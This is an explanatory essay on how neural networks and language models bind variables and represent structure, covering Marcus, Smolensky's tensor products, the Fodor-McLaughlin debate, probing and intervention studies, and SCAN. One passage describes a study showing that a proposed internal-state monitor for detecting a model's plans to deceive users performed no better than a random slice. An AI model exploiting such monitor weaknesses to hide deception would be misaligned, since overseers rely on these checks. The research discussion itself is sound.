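Marcus accepted that a neural network can learn such a rule. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a single weight w can treat the four training numbers as the quantities 10, 4, 14 and 0. Training sets w to 1, and the network then copies 15 and any other number correctly. But a network this simple is inflexible. It can learn to double a number but could never learn the arbitrary pairings in a phone book. Marcus concluded that the mind must perform operations over variables, and that the open question was how neurons carry them out. He later argued for hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic parts.

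One objection is that the example assumes its own answer. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that the input units and output units are separate sets, so no single function between them has to count as "the same". We see copying at once on paper because the columns line up, but nothing in the network pairs the fourth input unit with the fourth output unit. Training would go just as well if someone shuffled the output units. I think this is right, but it doesn't make the network a good model of people. It shows that people bring to the task the assumption that every column works alike.

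### Ga ti ga

*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) tested whether babies could recognize a pattern in syllables they had never heard. Each baby heard two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern. Some heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB ones such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, like "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long the baby looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Babies tend to look longer at what is unfamiliar, and 15 of the 16 in the first experiment looked longer when they heard the new pattern.

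Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In one, the researchers chose syllables so that the babies could not succeed by tracking features of sound, such as whether a consonant is voiced. In the other, they compared AAB with ABB, so that the babies could not succeed just by detecting a doubled syllable.

Within a year, connectionists and others had published at least nine models of the result. Marcus had shown that a standard network of the kind Jeffrey Elman designed, which learns to predict the next word, failed on the new syllables. Mark Seidenberg and Elman replied with a similar network that could distinguish the patterns, but during training it received a signal telling it whether two syllables were the same. They argued that a seven-month-old has already learned from experience and may have picked up a sense of sameness that way. Marcus answered that the training signal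 now supplied the rule, and that Seidenberg and Elman hadn't explained where a baby would get such a signal.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes added a second hidden layer and froze some of the weights after training. Their network then learned new sentences faster when the sentences fitted the old pattern. This matches the original result, but Marcus and a colleague found a case where the network failed. After training on ABA sentences, including "wo fe wo", it favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. The babies followed the pattern and treated "fe wo wo" as the one that didn't fit.

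Other models succeeded with units that stood for positions in the sentence, or with a small memory that compared each syllable with earlier ones. Marcus counted all of these as implementations of operations over variables. His test, which he applied consistently, was whether the design guarantees that the operation treats every syllable alike. But by that test, any network that succeeds for the right reason supports his view, so a critic could fairly ask what kind of success would have counted against it. He left open whether learning alone could produce such an operation, and Seidenberg and Elman's reply didn't settle that.

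A later study complicates the view that infants naturally learn algebraic rules. Marcus et al. (2007) played infants the same patterns in musical tones, instrument sounds and animal noises, and the infants didn't learn them. They could recognise a pattern in these sounds only if they had first heard it in speech. An operation over variables should work on any value, so either the infants' version is restricted or something about speech makes them apply it.

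### What sharing weights and copying by attention change

Marcus's network fails because it learns each digit with separate weights. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran his task with five-digit numbers, training on the even ones and testing on the odd ones. One of the networks was convolutional, meaning it slides one small set of weights along the input to compute every output digit. What it learned from the first four columns therefore applied to the fifth, and it copied the odd numbers correctly. The designers had built in the assumption that all columns work alike, but the network learned copying from the examples.

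A transformer shares its weights across positions in the same way, and it can copy tokens through attention. Researchers have found what they call induction heads among a transformer's many attention units, or heads. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), if the current token appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. Marcus trained Elman's network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and found that it couldn't complete "a blicket is a". At the second "a", an induction head would attend to "blicket", which followed the first "a", and make it more likely to come next. This doesn't establish how far transformers learn to bind variables more generally.

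The old problem can still return at the output, where each token has its own list of numbers. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that when those lists are long, a simple attention network trained to copy does not learn to copy symbols it never saw in training. Adding one parameter per head fixed this by letting the head pass on a token's numbers multiplied by a single learned amount, which is very similar to Marcus's network with one weight.

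*To See the Unseen* (2026) traces the failure to what transformers learn about tokens that never appear in training. Such a token is never the right answer, so the network learns not to produce it, just as Marcus's last output unit learned always to give 0. The output vectors of unseen tokens also become nearly identical, so the network can't distinguish them. All the models generalised to unseen tokens when every token's numbers were frozen at their random starting values, and those with a built-in copying mechanism did so more accurately. Freezing isn't a practical fix for a general language model, which usually benefits from adjusting those numbers.

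A built-in copying path may be more practical. The copy-paste models of 2026, which have one, copied random sequences better than ordinary transformers of the same size and used far fewer induction heads.

Commercial-scale models have a milder version of the same problem. Their vocabularies include some tokens that rarely appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found these "glitch tokens" in a wide range of language models, where they can cause incorrect behaviour.

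## How can a list of numbers hold a structured sentence?

To represent "Ann teaches Bill", a network has to encode both people and which of them is the teacher. The simplest way to represent both people is to add their lists of numbers, but the sum loses their roles. If Ann is (1, 0) and Bill is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) whoever is teaching. Adding a third list for "teaches" doesn't help, because a sum is the same in any order.

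Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network, including the brain, can tie a piece of information to its place in a structure. The problem also arises outside language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that 4 − 7 is different from 7 − 4, and "if P then Q" is different from "if Q then P".

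### Multiplying people by roles

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) gave each role its own pattern and multiplied it by the pattern of whoever fills the role. Suppose the teacher role is (1, 1) and the pupil role is (1, −1). The network needs one unit for every pairing of a number from the person's pattern with a number from the role's pattern, so four units here, and each unit's activity is the product of its two numbers.

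We can arrange the four units in a square, with a row for each number in the person's pattern. Ann as teacher then has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and Bill as pupil has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Adding the two squares unit by unit gives the whole sentence. The reversed sentence has the same numbers in different places:

| | Ann teaches Bill | Bill teaches Ann |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
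| Second row | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

To find the teacher, the network multiplies each row by (½, ½) and adds the products. For "Ann teaches Bill", the first row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the second gives ½ − ½ = 0. The result is (1, 0), which stands for Ann. Multiplying by (½, −½) instead gives (0, 1), so the pupil is Bill. For "Bill teaches Ann", the same two steps give Bill as teacher and Ann as pupil.

The vector (½, ½) works because it gives 1 when multiplied by the teacher pattern and 0 when multiplied by the pupil pattern, so whoever is bound to pupil drops out. Smolensky called it an unbinding vector. In general, if each part, or filler, has a pattern f and each role has a pattern r, the code for a structure is

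s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

where ⊗ is the tensor product, the operation that multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in the other. To recover filler i, the network multiplies s by an unbinding vector uᵢ that gives 1 with role i and 0 with every other role in the structure.

Smolensky proved that such vectors exist, and that recovery is exact, when the role patterns are linearly independent (no pattern is a weighted sum of the others). Each role must also have only one filler. Two role units allow at most two linearly independent patterns. Suppose a designer adds a third role, for the school, with the pattern (1, 0), which is half of teacher plus half of pupil. Any vector whose dot product is 1 with teacher and 0 with pupil has a dot product of ½ with school, so a request for the teacher returns Ann plus half of Hillside.

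A network can also multiply the code by the role's own pattern instead of an unbinding vector. If the role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that any two of them multiply to zero, this returns the right filler at a different scale. For "Ann teaches Bill", multiplying by the teacher pattern gives (2, 0), which is twice Ann's pattern. If the role patterns overlap, the result also includes the other fillers, in proportion to the overlap.

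Smolensky calculated how fast the intrusions build up when a designer picks the role patterns at random. With N role units, the average overlap between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). For 101 role units that is 0.08, so the wrong fillers together are as strong as the right one once the structure has about 13 parts. With 10,001 role units the limit is about 126 parts. This estimate adds up the size of every intrusion, although in practice some cancel out. Accuracy falls gradually as parts are added, whereas a memory with a fixed number of slots can hold nothing more once they are full.

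### What the method explains and what it costs

Most earlier ways of putting structured data into networks are special cases of the tensor product. If the role patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each column of the square becomes a separate group of units for one role, as Hinton had proposed. Rumelhart and McClelland's verb network is another case, with a sound as the filler and its two neighbours as the role.

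A tensor product represents Ann as teacher and Ann as pupil with different patterns, but both are made from the same Ann pattern, and the network can recover that pattern from either one. This answers Hinton's worry about what makes both patterns represent Ann.

Solving Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem with longer sentences takes a further step, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" still gets the same sum as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The network can treat the code for each clause as a filler and multiply it by a further role, such as first clause or second clause, before adding the results. The two sentences then get different codes.

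The representation grows quickly with nesting. The number of units is the number of filler units times the number of role units, and each level of nesting multiplies it by the number of role units again. With 100 units for words and 10 for roles, a simple sentence needs 1,000 units, a clause inside it needs 10,000, and a clause inside that clause needs 100,000.

### Smaller codes

Some of the networks that Smolensky reviewed saved space by leaving out many of the products. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, keep all the products but add them together in groups, so the result is no longer than the pattern for a single word. For patterns of two numbers, the groups are the two diagonals of the square. Ann as teacher has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so each diagonal adds up to 1 and the code is (1, 1). Bill as teacher has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which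 also gives (1, 1), so two numbers are too few to tell them apart. With random patterns of several hundred numbers, such collisions are very unlikely, but the network recovers only a noisy copy of the filler, so it has to compare the copy with the patterns it knows and pick the closest.

Vector symbolic architectures are the wider family of systems that compute with codes like these. In one version, every pattern is a long random list of 1s and −1s, and binding means multiplying two lists number by number. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, multiplying by the same role a second time undoes the binding. If the code for a sentence is Ann × teacher + Bill × pupil, multiplying it by teacher gives Ann plus a leftover, Bill × pupil × teacher, that looks like random noise. Longer lists make Ann easier to pick out.

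Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) learns to compress expressions. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, illustrates it with a network of three groups of input units, three groups of output units, and a hidden layer the size of one group. To encode "A and B", a designer puts the patterns for A, "and" and B into the three input groups and trains the network to reproduce them at the output. The hidden layer then has to hold the whole expression in a third of the space. Its pattern can be fed back in as one part of a larger expression, such as "(A and B) and C", and the output half of the network can unpack the result step by step.

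### Working on a sentence without unpacking it

A program that turns "Ann teaches Bill" into "Bill teaches Ann" has to find the two names and exchange them. With the tensor product code above, a network can do the same by changing the sign of the second number in each row. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, −1) and (1, 1), which is the code for "Bill teaches Ann". The change of sign turns the teacher pattern into the pupil pattern and vice versa. It would work for any two names, including names the network had never processed, and the pattern for Ann or Bill never appears on its own.

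In this case a designer would choose the weights, but Chalmers tested in 1990 whether a network could learn an operation of this kind. He used short sentences such as "John love Michael" and their passives, in this case "Michael is love by John". Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences, including those with the same name as subject and object, and 125 passive ones. He first trained a RAAM to compress all of them. He then trained a separate network on some of the pairs to convert the compressed code of an active sentence into that of its passive. When he gave this network the codes of the remaining active sentences, the RAAM decoded every output into the correct passive.

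The second network had no step that extracted the names, and it hadn't just memorised pairs, because it succeeded on new sentences. However, the RAAM had also been trained on the test sentences, so they were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on a random sample of the sentences, it was much less reliable on the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* traces this weakness to the patterns Chalmers chose for the individual words, and reports 100 per cent generalisation on his original sentences with different patterns.

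Robert Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, set a higher standard by asking whether a network could handle a word in a grammatical position it had never occupied in training, as people can. He examined six models, including Chalmers's and Smolensky's, and concluded that none had clearly done this. In several cases the training sentences had probably included every word in every position. Chalmers showed that a network can operate on the structure of a compressed sentence, but his experiment used a tiny language and tested words only in positions they had occupied in training.

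### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They held that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present every time the other is. For example, anyone who writes "Ann teaches Bill" also writes "Ann". But when the four units have the activities 1, 1, 1 and −1, the pattern (1, 0) is not active anywhere. In their view, the code represents a structure without having one. They argued that because the parts are absent, they can't cause anything, and no mental process could respond to them.

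Part of this complaint is correct. Someone could also divide the same four activities into the fillers (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). The products add up to the same square, so the activities alone don't determine which parts they have.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why minds have to be. They held that systematicity is a law of nature, and that a theory should make it follow from the design of the mind. Smolensky's method allows systematicity but doesn't require it. For example, a network could change the sign of the second number in the first row only. Given "Ann teaches Bill", it would produce the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which decode as two pupils, Ann and Bill, and no teacher. That network is as easy to wire up as the one that works. Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time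 would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin were right.

### The replies

Tim van Gelder (1990), in *Compositionality*, distinguished two ways in which a whole can have parts. In a concatenative scheme, such as writing, the whole physically contains its parts. In a functional scheme it doesn't, but reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover them. The logician Kurt Gödel's method of turning formulas into numbers is functional. If Ann is 1, teaches is 2 and Bill is 3, then "Ann teaches Bill" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³, or 2,250, and "Bill teaches Ann" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹, or 360. Dividing out the prime factors recovers the words in order, though no part of the numeral 2,250 stands for Ann. Van Gelder argued that classical theories need concatenation, so a network with functional structure could have compositional representations without being a classical system.

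Aydede thought both sides had misdescribed the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn had required only that representations have a combinatorial structure that fixes their meaning and that mental processes respond to that structure. Neither condition mentions concatenation. To count as a notation for logic, a scheme must give different sentences different codes and have a definite procedure for recovering the parts. Tensor products do both when the role patterns are independent. So if a network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, it is a new kind of classical system, and van Gelder was wrong to present it as a rival. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) reached a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that on close analysis the supposed counterexamples do use syntactically structured representations.

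Smolensky's answer was that symbolic structure can explain what a mind does without causing it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarized the proposal as saying that vectors encode classical trees, and that these trees explain compositionality although they cause nothing. He thought this claimed the classical explanation without being entitled to it. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, also took the classical side, arguing that even honeybees have systematic navigational abilities that networks without real constituents can't explain.

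The causal objection is the weaker of Fodor and McLaughlin's two. When the network flips the signs in the second column, the outcome depends on who was bound to which role. If Carol had been the teacher, the same operation would have made her the pupil. The activities of the four units are the only physical causes, but the same is true of the voltages in an ordinary computer, and nobody concludes that its symbols have no effect. The four activities can be divided in more than one way, but this is no more of a problem than the fact that the same string of bits in a computer's memory can be a letter or a number, depending on the program that reads it. A computer does have a separate place for each symbol, which a tensor product code lacks, but Fodor and McLaughlin needed a reason why processes can respond to structure only in that form. Aydede noted that they treated this as obvious and gave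 no argument for it.

Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a guarantee is a stronger objection, but it applies to both sides. Aizawa's machine with the three names showed that a symbolic system isn't automatically systematic either. A connectionist can require a network to use the same weights for every row, which rules out the faulty sign change for all names at once. This is one general assumption, much like the classicist's assumption that any name may fill any place, but it doesn't explain why brains would satisfy it.

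Smolensky's position was also less stable than either side admitted. He didn't want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought the result would be "just as brittle" as the programs. But when recovery is exact and the operations treat every filler alike, a tensor product network does what a symbolic program would do, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of it as an implementation is fair. It becomes a real alternative only when roles overlap or weights respond to particular fillers, but then it also starts making unsystematic mistakes. Smolensky hoped these mistakes would resemble the ones people make.

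Smolensky let the designer decide which roles a structure has, although he also described a procedure for learning the best patterns for them. If networks learned such codes through ordinary training, that would begin to explain where the codes come from. McCoy and colleagues report that tensor products closely approximate the internal vectors of several trained networks, including large language models.

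## Do trained networks build symbolic structure on their own?

A language model's internal patterns come from training, and nobody chooses roles for it. To find out whether it has anything like a role or a variable, researchers have to study the numbers it computes as it runs.

### What probes and interventions can show

A transformer computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token and updates it at each layer. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from these vectors. For example, they might collect the vectors for "Bill" from thousands of sentences, half with Bill as the teacher and half with Bill as the pupil, and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about who teaches whom.

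But the network may not use that information. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that a probe can succeed even when the property is random noise irrelevant to the network's task. They also describe a transformer whose vectors contained the hidden variables behind a set of problems. It failed on problems that differed in kind from its training examples because it didn't use those variables to solve them.

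A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In the most common version, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "Ann teaches Bill" and "Bill teaches Ann", each followed by "Who is the teacher?" The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces one internal vector with the matching vector from the second. If the answer changes from Ann to Bill, the network was using something in that vector.

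Even then, the vector may affect only how the network reports the teacher, not how it works out who the teacher is. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *A Bag of Concepts?*, which tested a proposal to monitor language models by reading a small part of their internal state as words. Such a monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". In three language models, probes could tell who did what almost perfectly from the full internal-state vectors, but did worse on the proposed part than on a random part of the same size. In two of the models, pushing the internal state in a direction associated with a role changed the answers about who did what, but it changed which person the model tied to which role no more than equally strong control pushes did.

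### Following a chain of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on a task that an ordinary computer solves by looking up values in memory. Each input was a program of 17 lines. Sixteen lines set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the last asked for the value of one variable. A shortened version might read b = 8, m = 3, q = b, z = q, and then ask for z. The answer is 8, found by following a chain of three steps from z to q to b to 8. Chains had one to four steps, and every program contained other chains as distractors.

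Wu and colleagues trained the transformer, which had 37.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 450,000 programs. For the first 800 steps of training it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12 per cent right, little better than guessing among ten digits. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had found two shortcuts. It gave the digit on the first line, or the digit on the second line if there was one. The shortcuts often worked because the procedure that generated the programs tended to start long chains near the top. After about 14,000 steps the network began learning to follow the chains, and it ended up getting over 99.9 per cent right on programs it had not trained on. Six runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

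To see how the network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of each program's chain, for example from b = 8 to b = 5. They ran the network on both versions and copied one internal vector at a time from the second run into the first. If this changed the answer from 8 to 5, the vector was carrying the value. In the middle layers the value moved along the chain, from the 8 to the b in q = b and then to the q in z = q. In the last layers, attention heads carried it to the end of the final line, where the network gives its answer. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each depth. In four-step programs, however, the signal disappeared after the second step.

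They also swapped only parts of a vector. Swapping the ten directions (weighted combinations of the vector's numbers) that best predicted the digit worked 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping the 26 that best predicted the variable's name worked 87.08 per cent of the time. So one vector holds both a name and a value, much as a computer's memory pairs an address with its content.

Probes alone would have missed this, because linear probes recovered the value of every variable from a single vector only 8.9 per cent of the time. The network may keep each value at its own line and never gather them in one place. This is likelier than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that it tracks only the values it needs. It reads from left to right and the question comes last, so it can't identify the relevant variable in advance. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* reports something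 similar in language models, which tend to collect the relevant parts of a text when asked about an object, without keeping a full running record.

The network kept its first-line shortcut. The general mechanism developed on top of it and overrides it when the answer is on another line. When Wu and colleagues varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, the network stayed accurate if the answer was on the second line or later. If the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, whereas a conventional interpreter would be equally accurate whichever line the answer was on.

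The general mechanism extended beyond its training. Holding back a tenth of the pairings between variables and digits from training barely changed accuracy. The network also followed chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. That is more steps than the network has layers, so it can't be following each chain at one step per layer, and the tracing experiments don't explain how it follows them. In a program of the usual length, a 13-step chain leaves only three other lines for competing digits, so the long-chain tests are easier than they sound.

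### Tags that tie words together

A network trained only on tiny programs might be a special case. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied language models trained on ordinary text. In a typical input, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to answer which city Bob lives in. The fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand can come from the model's weights, but the link between Bob and Thailand has to come from the text.

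Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal tag, which they called a binding ID. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's. They also proposed that the vector for a word is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the tag.

If so, researchers should be able to swap the tags by arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at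 least 97 per cent, as expected, since Alice and France then share a tag again. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with tags from one about coloured shapes and only 47 per cent with tags from one about biographies, against 33 per cent for guessing. Binding IDs appeared only in the larger models, and on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

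Adding a tag is much simpler than Smolensky's multiplication. It is enough here because each word has its own vector, so the model doesn't have to represent the whole sentence with a single vector. But a shared tag records only that two words belong together, not which of them did what to the other. Vegner and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't test systematicity, because its relations, such as Alice living in France, can't be reversed.

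With short lists, later researchers found that models mostly look a pair up by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on longer ones, using pairs of texts like these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
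| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the end of the second text into the model's run on the original text, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector encodes a place in the list, the model will output "jam", from the second pair. If it encodes the name Ann, the model will output "ale". If it contains a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model will output "pie".

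Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that nine models used all three signals. In lists of 20 pairs, place explained the models' answers near the beginning and the end, but only about 20 per cent of their behaviour in the middle, where it indicated only a rough area instead of a single pair. There the models relied more on names and pointers. They need pointers because they read from left to right. When a model processes "Ann" in "Ann loves pie", it has not reached "pie" yet, so it can't store the pie with Ann. To answer "Who loves pie?", it has to follow a pointer from "pie" back to "Ann". A formula that combined the three signals agreed 95 per cent with the models' predictions for the next token.

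Two studies from 2026 looked for where these signals are. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* separates the order signal from the word signal inside attention. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models (2026)* describes a grid in a small part of the model's internal state, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation. Moving the state from one cell to another changes the attribute that the model predicts. This is real variable binding, in that the model links arbitrary words and retrieves them later, but its lookup becomes less precise in the middle of a long list, unlike a symbolic program's.

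### The babies' test, inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B, an open language model, a version of the patterns that Marcus had played to infants. A prompt might contain "dog cup dog" and "sun hat sun", followed by "pen box". The correct continuation is "pen", because the pattern is ABA. The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar combinations. It got 95 per cent right.

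Yang and colleagues traced this to attention heads that work in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record which position it matches, here the first. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these records to predict that the missing word will also match the first position. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the first word of the unfinished example and copy it. Despite their name, most symbolic induction heads are not the induction heads that copy repeated text.

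To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different parts. In "dog cup dog" (ABA) the last word repeats the first, and in "cup dog dog" (ABB) it repeats the second. As predicted, copying the output of the relevant heads from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt pushed the model from the ABA answer, "pen", towards the ABB answer, "box". Disabling the heads with the largest effects soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas a control test required disabling almost all the model's heads to get the same result. The copying scores come from only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The heads' outputs also kept some trace of the particular words, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the model's variables are only approximately abstract.

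A later version of the study, which covered 13 models and added analogies between letter strings and between words, found the same three stages in three of the four model families. The evidence was weaker in GPT-2, the oldest. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the stages already work before a model has had enough examples to do well. Copying in internal states from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent when the prompt had no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent when it had one. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models (2025)* reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and apply it.

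The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which encode the task a set of examples demonstrates. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer (2026)* cites evidence that interventions on function vectors can change a model's behaviour as expected but fail to carry over when the input format changes, whereas a genuine variable should not depend on the format.

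### Replacing the vectors with a formula

The studies of tags and heads each isolate one mechanism. McCoy and colleagues asked whether Smolensky's tensor products could account for a network's whole internal code. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow in a network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector.

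The researchers first guess which roles the network uses, such as each letter's position counted from both ends. They then fit a tensor product formula, with one pattern for each letter and one for each role, to match the encoder's output as closely as possible. Finally, they give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's. In all ten copies of the network they trained, the decoder still got at least 99.98 per cent of the lists right. A formula that gave every letter the same role did badly on this task, but it worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order didn't matter. The method is therefore sensitive to what a network has learned.

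McCoy and colleagues then applied DISCOVER to seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They studied the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula worked perfectly. For more complex ones, the decoder often did better with the formula than with the model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the formula and 71 per cent from the original vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's code is a noisy version of the formula. But like a probe, a separate decoder can't show that the language model uses the structure.

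For that they used only GPT-OSS and had it produce the answers. They tested six tasks from four domains: arithmetic, logic (syllogisms), computer code, and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question). At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with vectors computed by the formula, and GPT-OSS wrote its answer from these. Without the substitution, it got 76 per cent of syllogisms and 94 per cent of passives right, and over 96 per cent on the other tasks. With it, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points lower. The best formula used roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and treated each token's vector as a code for that token and everything before it.

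Because a tensor product code is a sum, researchers can also change one part of it. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract the formula's code for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its code for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, including changing a number in a sum and moving a letter from one list to another, and the edits worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace it. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of later words, so the model seems to spread structure across the sentence. These results count against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of such a code can't cause anything.

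The model could still have a separate, unrelated pattern for every pairing of a word with a role, as Fodor and Pylyshyn feared. To check, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without some of the pairings. For example, they left out every list with C in third place and then tested the formula on such lists. If the network had no consistent way of combining letters with places, the formula would do no better than chance at putting letters in unfamiliar places, which for three letters means being right one time in six. It did much better than chance for all seven language models and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS, all except arithmetic.

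### Which roles, and how good a fit?

DISCOVER needs a person to propose the roles, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. Positions counted from both ends include positions counted from the left, so a formula with the richer roles would also fit a network that uses only the simpler ones. Plate's compressed codes and the other main vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the formula, so it would fit them too. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to show that networks bind roles to fillers in some way. They also say they have not explained how networks build these codes.

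It is harder to say how close a fit has to be. McCoy and colleagues counted how often GPT-OSS gave the correct answer with the formula, not how often it gave the same answer as it would have without it. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so a formula with the same accuracy could lead to mistakes on different ones. A tidied-up formula might even remove the model's mistakes, as it seems to have done with the full stops. The mistakes matter most for this debate because they are where a network would differ from an exact symbolic system.

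The tasks are also narrow. A short symbolic program could perfectly solve each of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, Wu's programs and the ABA patterns, but it couldn't handle most ordinary language. Outside such tasks the evidence is mixed. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that was excellent at predicting the next turn. But the map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and it found far fewer valid routes when researchers forced it to take detours.

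A structured code also does not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues hid pairings from their formula, but the language models' training data probably included most of them. The researchers suggest that a network may develop a structured code only for the pairings in its training data. Their example is an older method that learns one vector per word, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training could not have put its vector in the right place.

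## Do neural networks cope with new combinations of familiar parts?

A learner shows compositional generalisation when it copes with new combinations of parts it has already met separately. This is hard to test in a large language model because its vast training text might contain almost any combination. As Millière and Buckner explain, researchers therefore train networks on small artificial data sets and leave out chosen combinations. Most of these networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the results are better evidence about what ordinary training achieves than about the limits of the largest models.

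### Jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, invented a small language of commands called SCAN. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. A network reads a command and has to write out the actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| walk left and jump left | LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP |

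The rule for every command of the form "x twice" is to work out the actions for x and write them two times. Anyone who understands this rule and the word "jump" also understands "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They tried 180 configurations in each experiment. When trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8 per cent right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands still gave about 93 per cent accuracy.

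They then trained the network on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but on "jump" only as a command by itself. That one command made up about a tenth of the training examples, so it appeared often. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2 per cent right.

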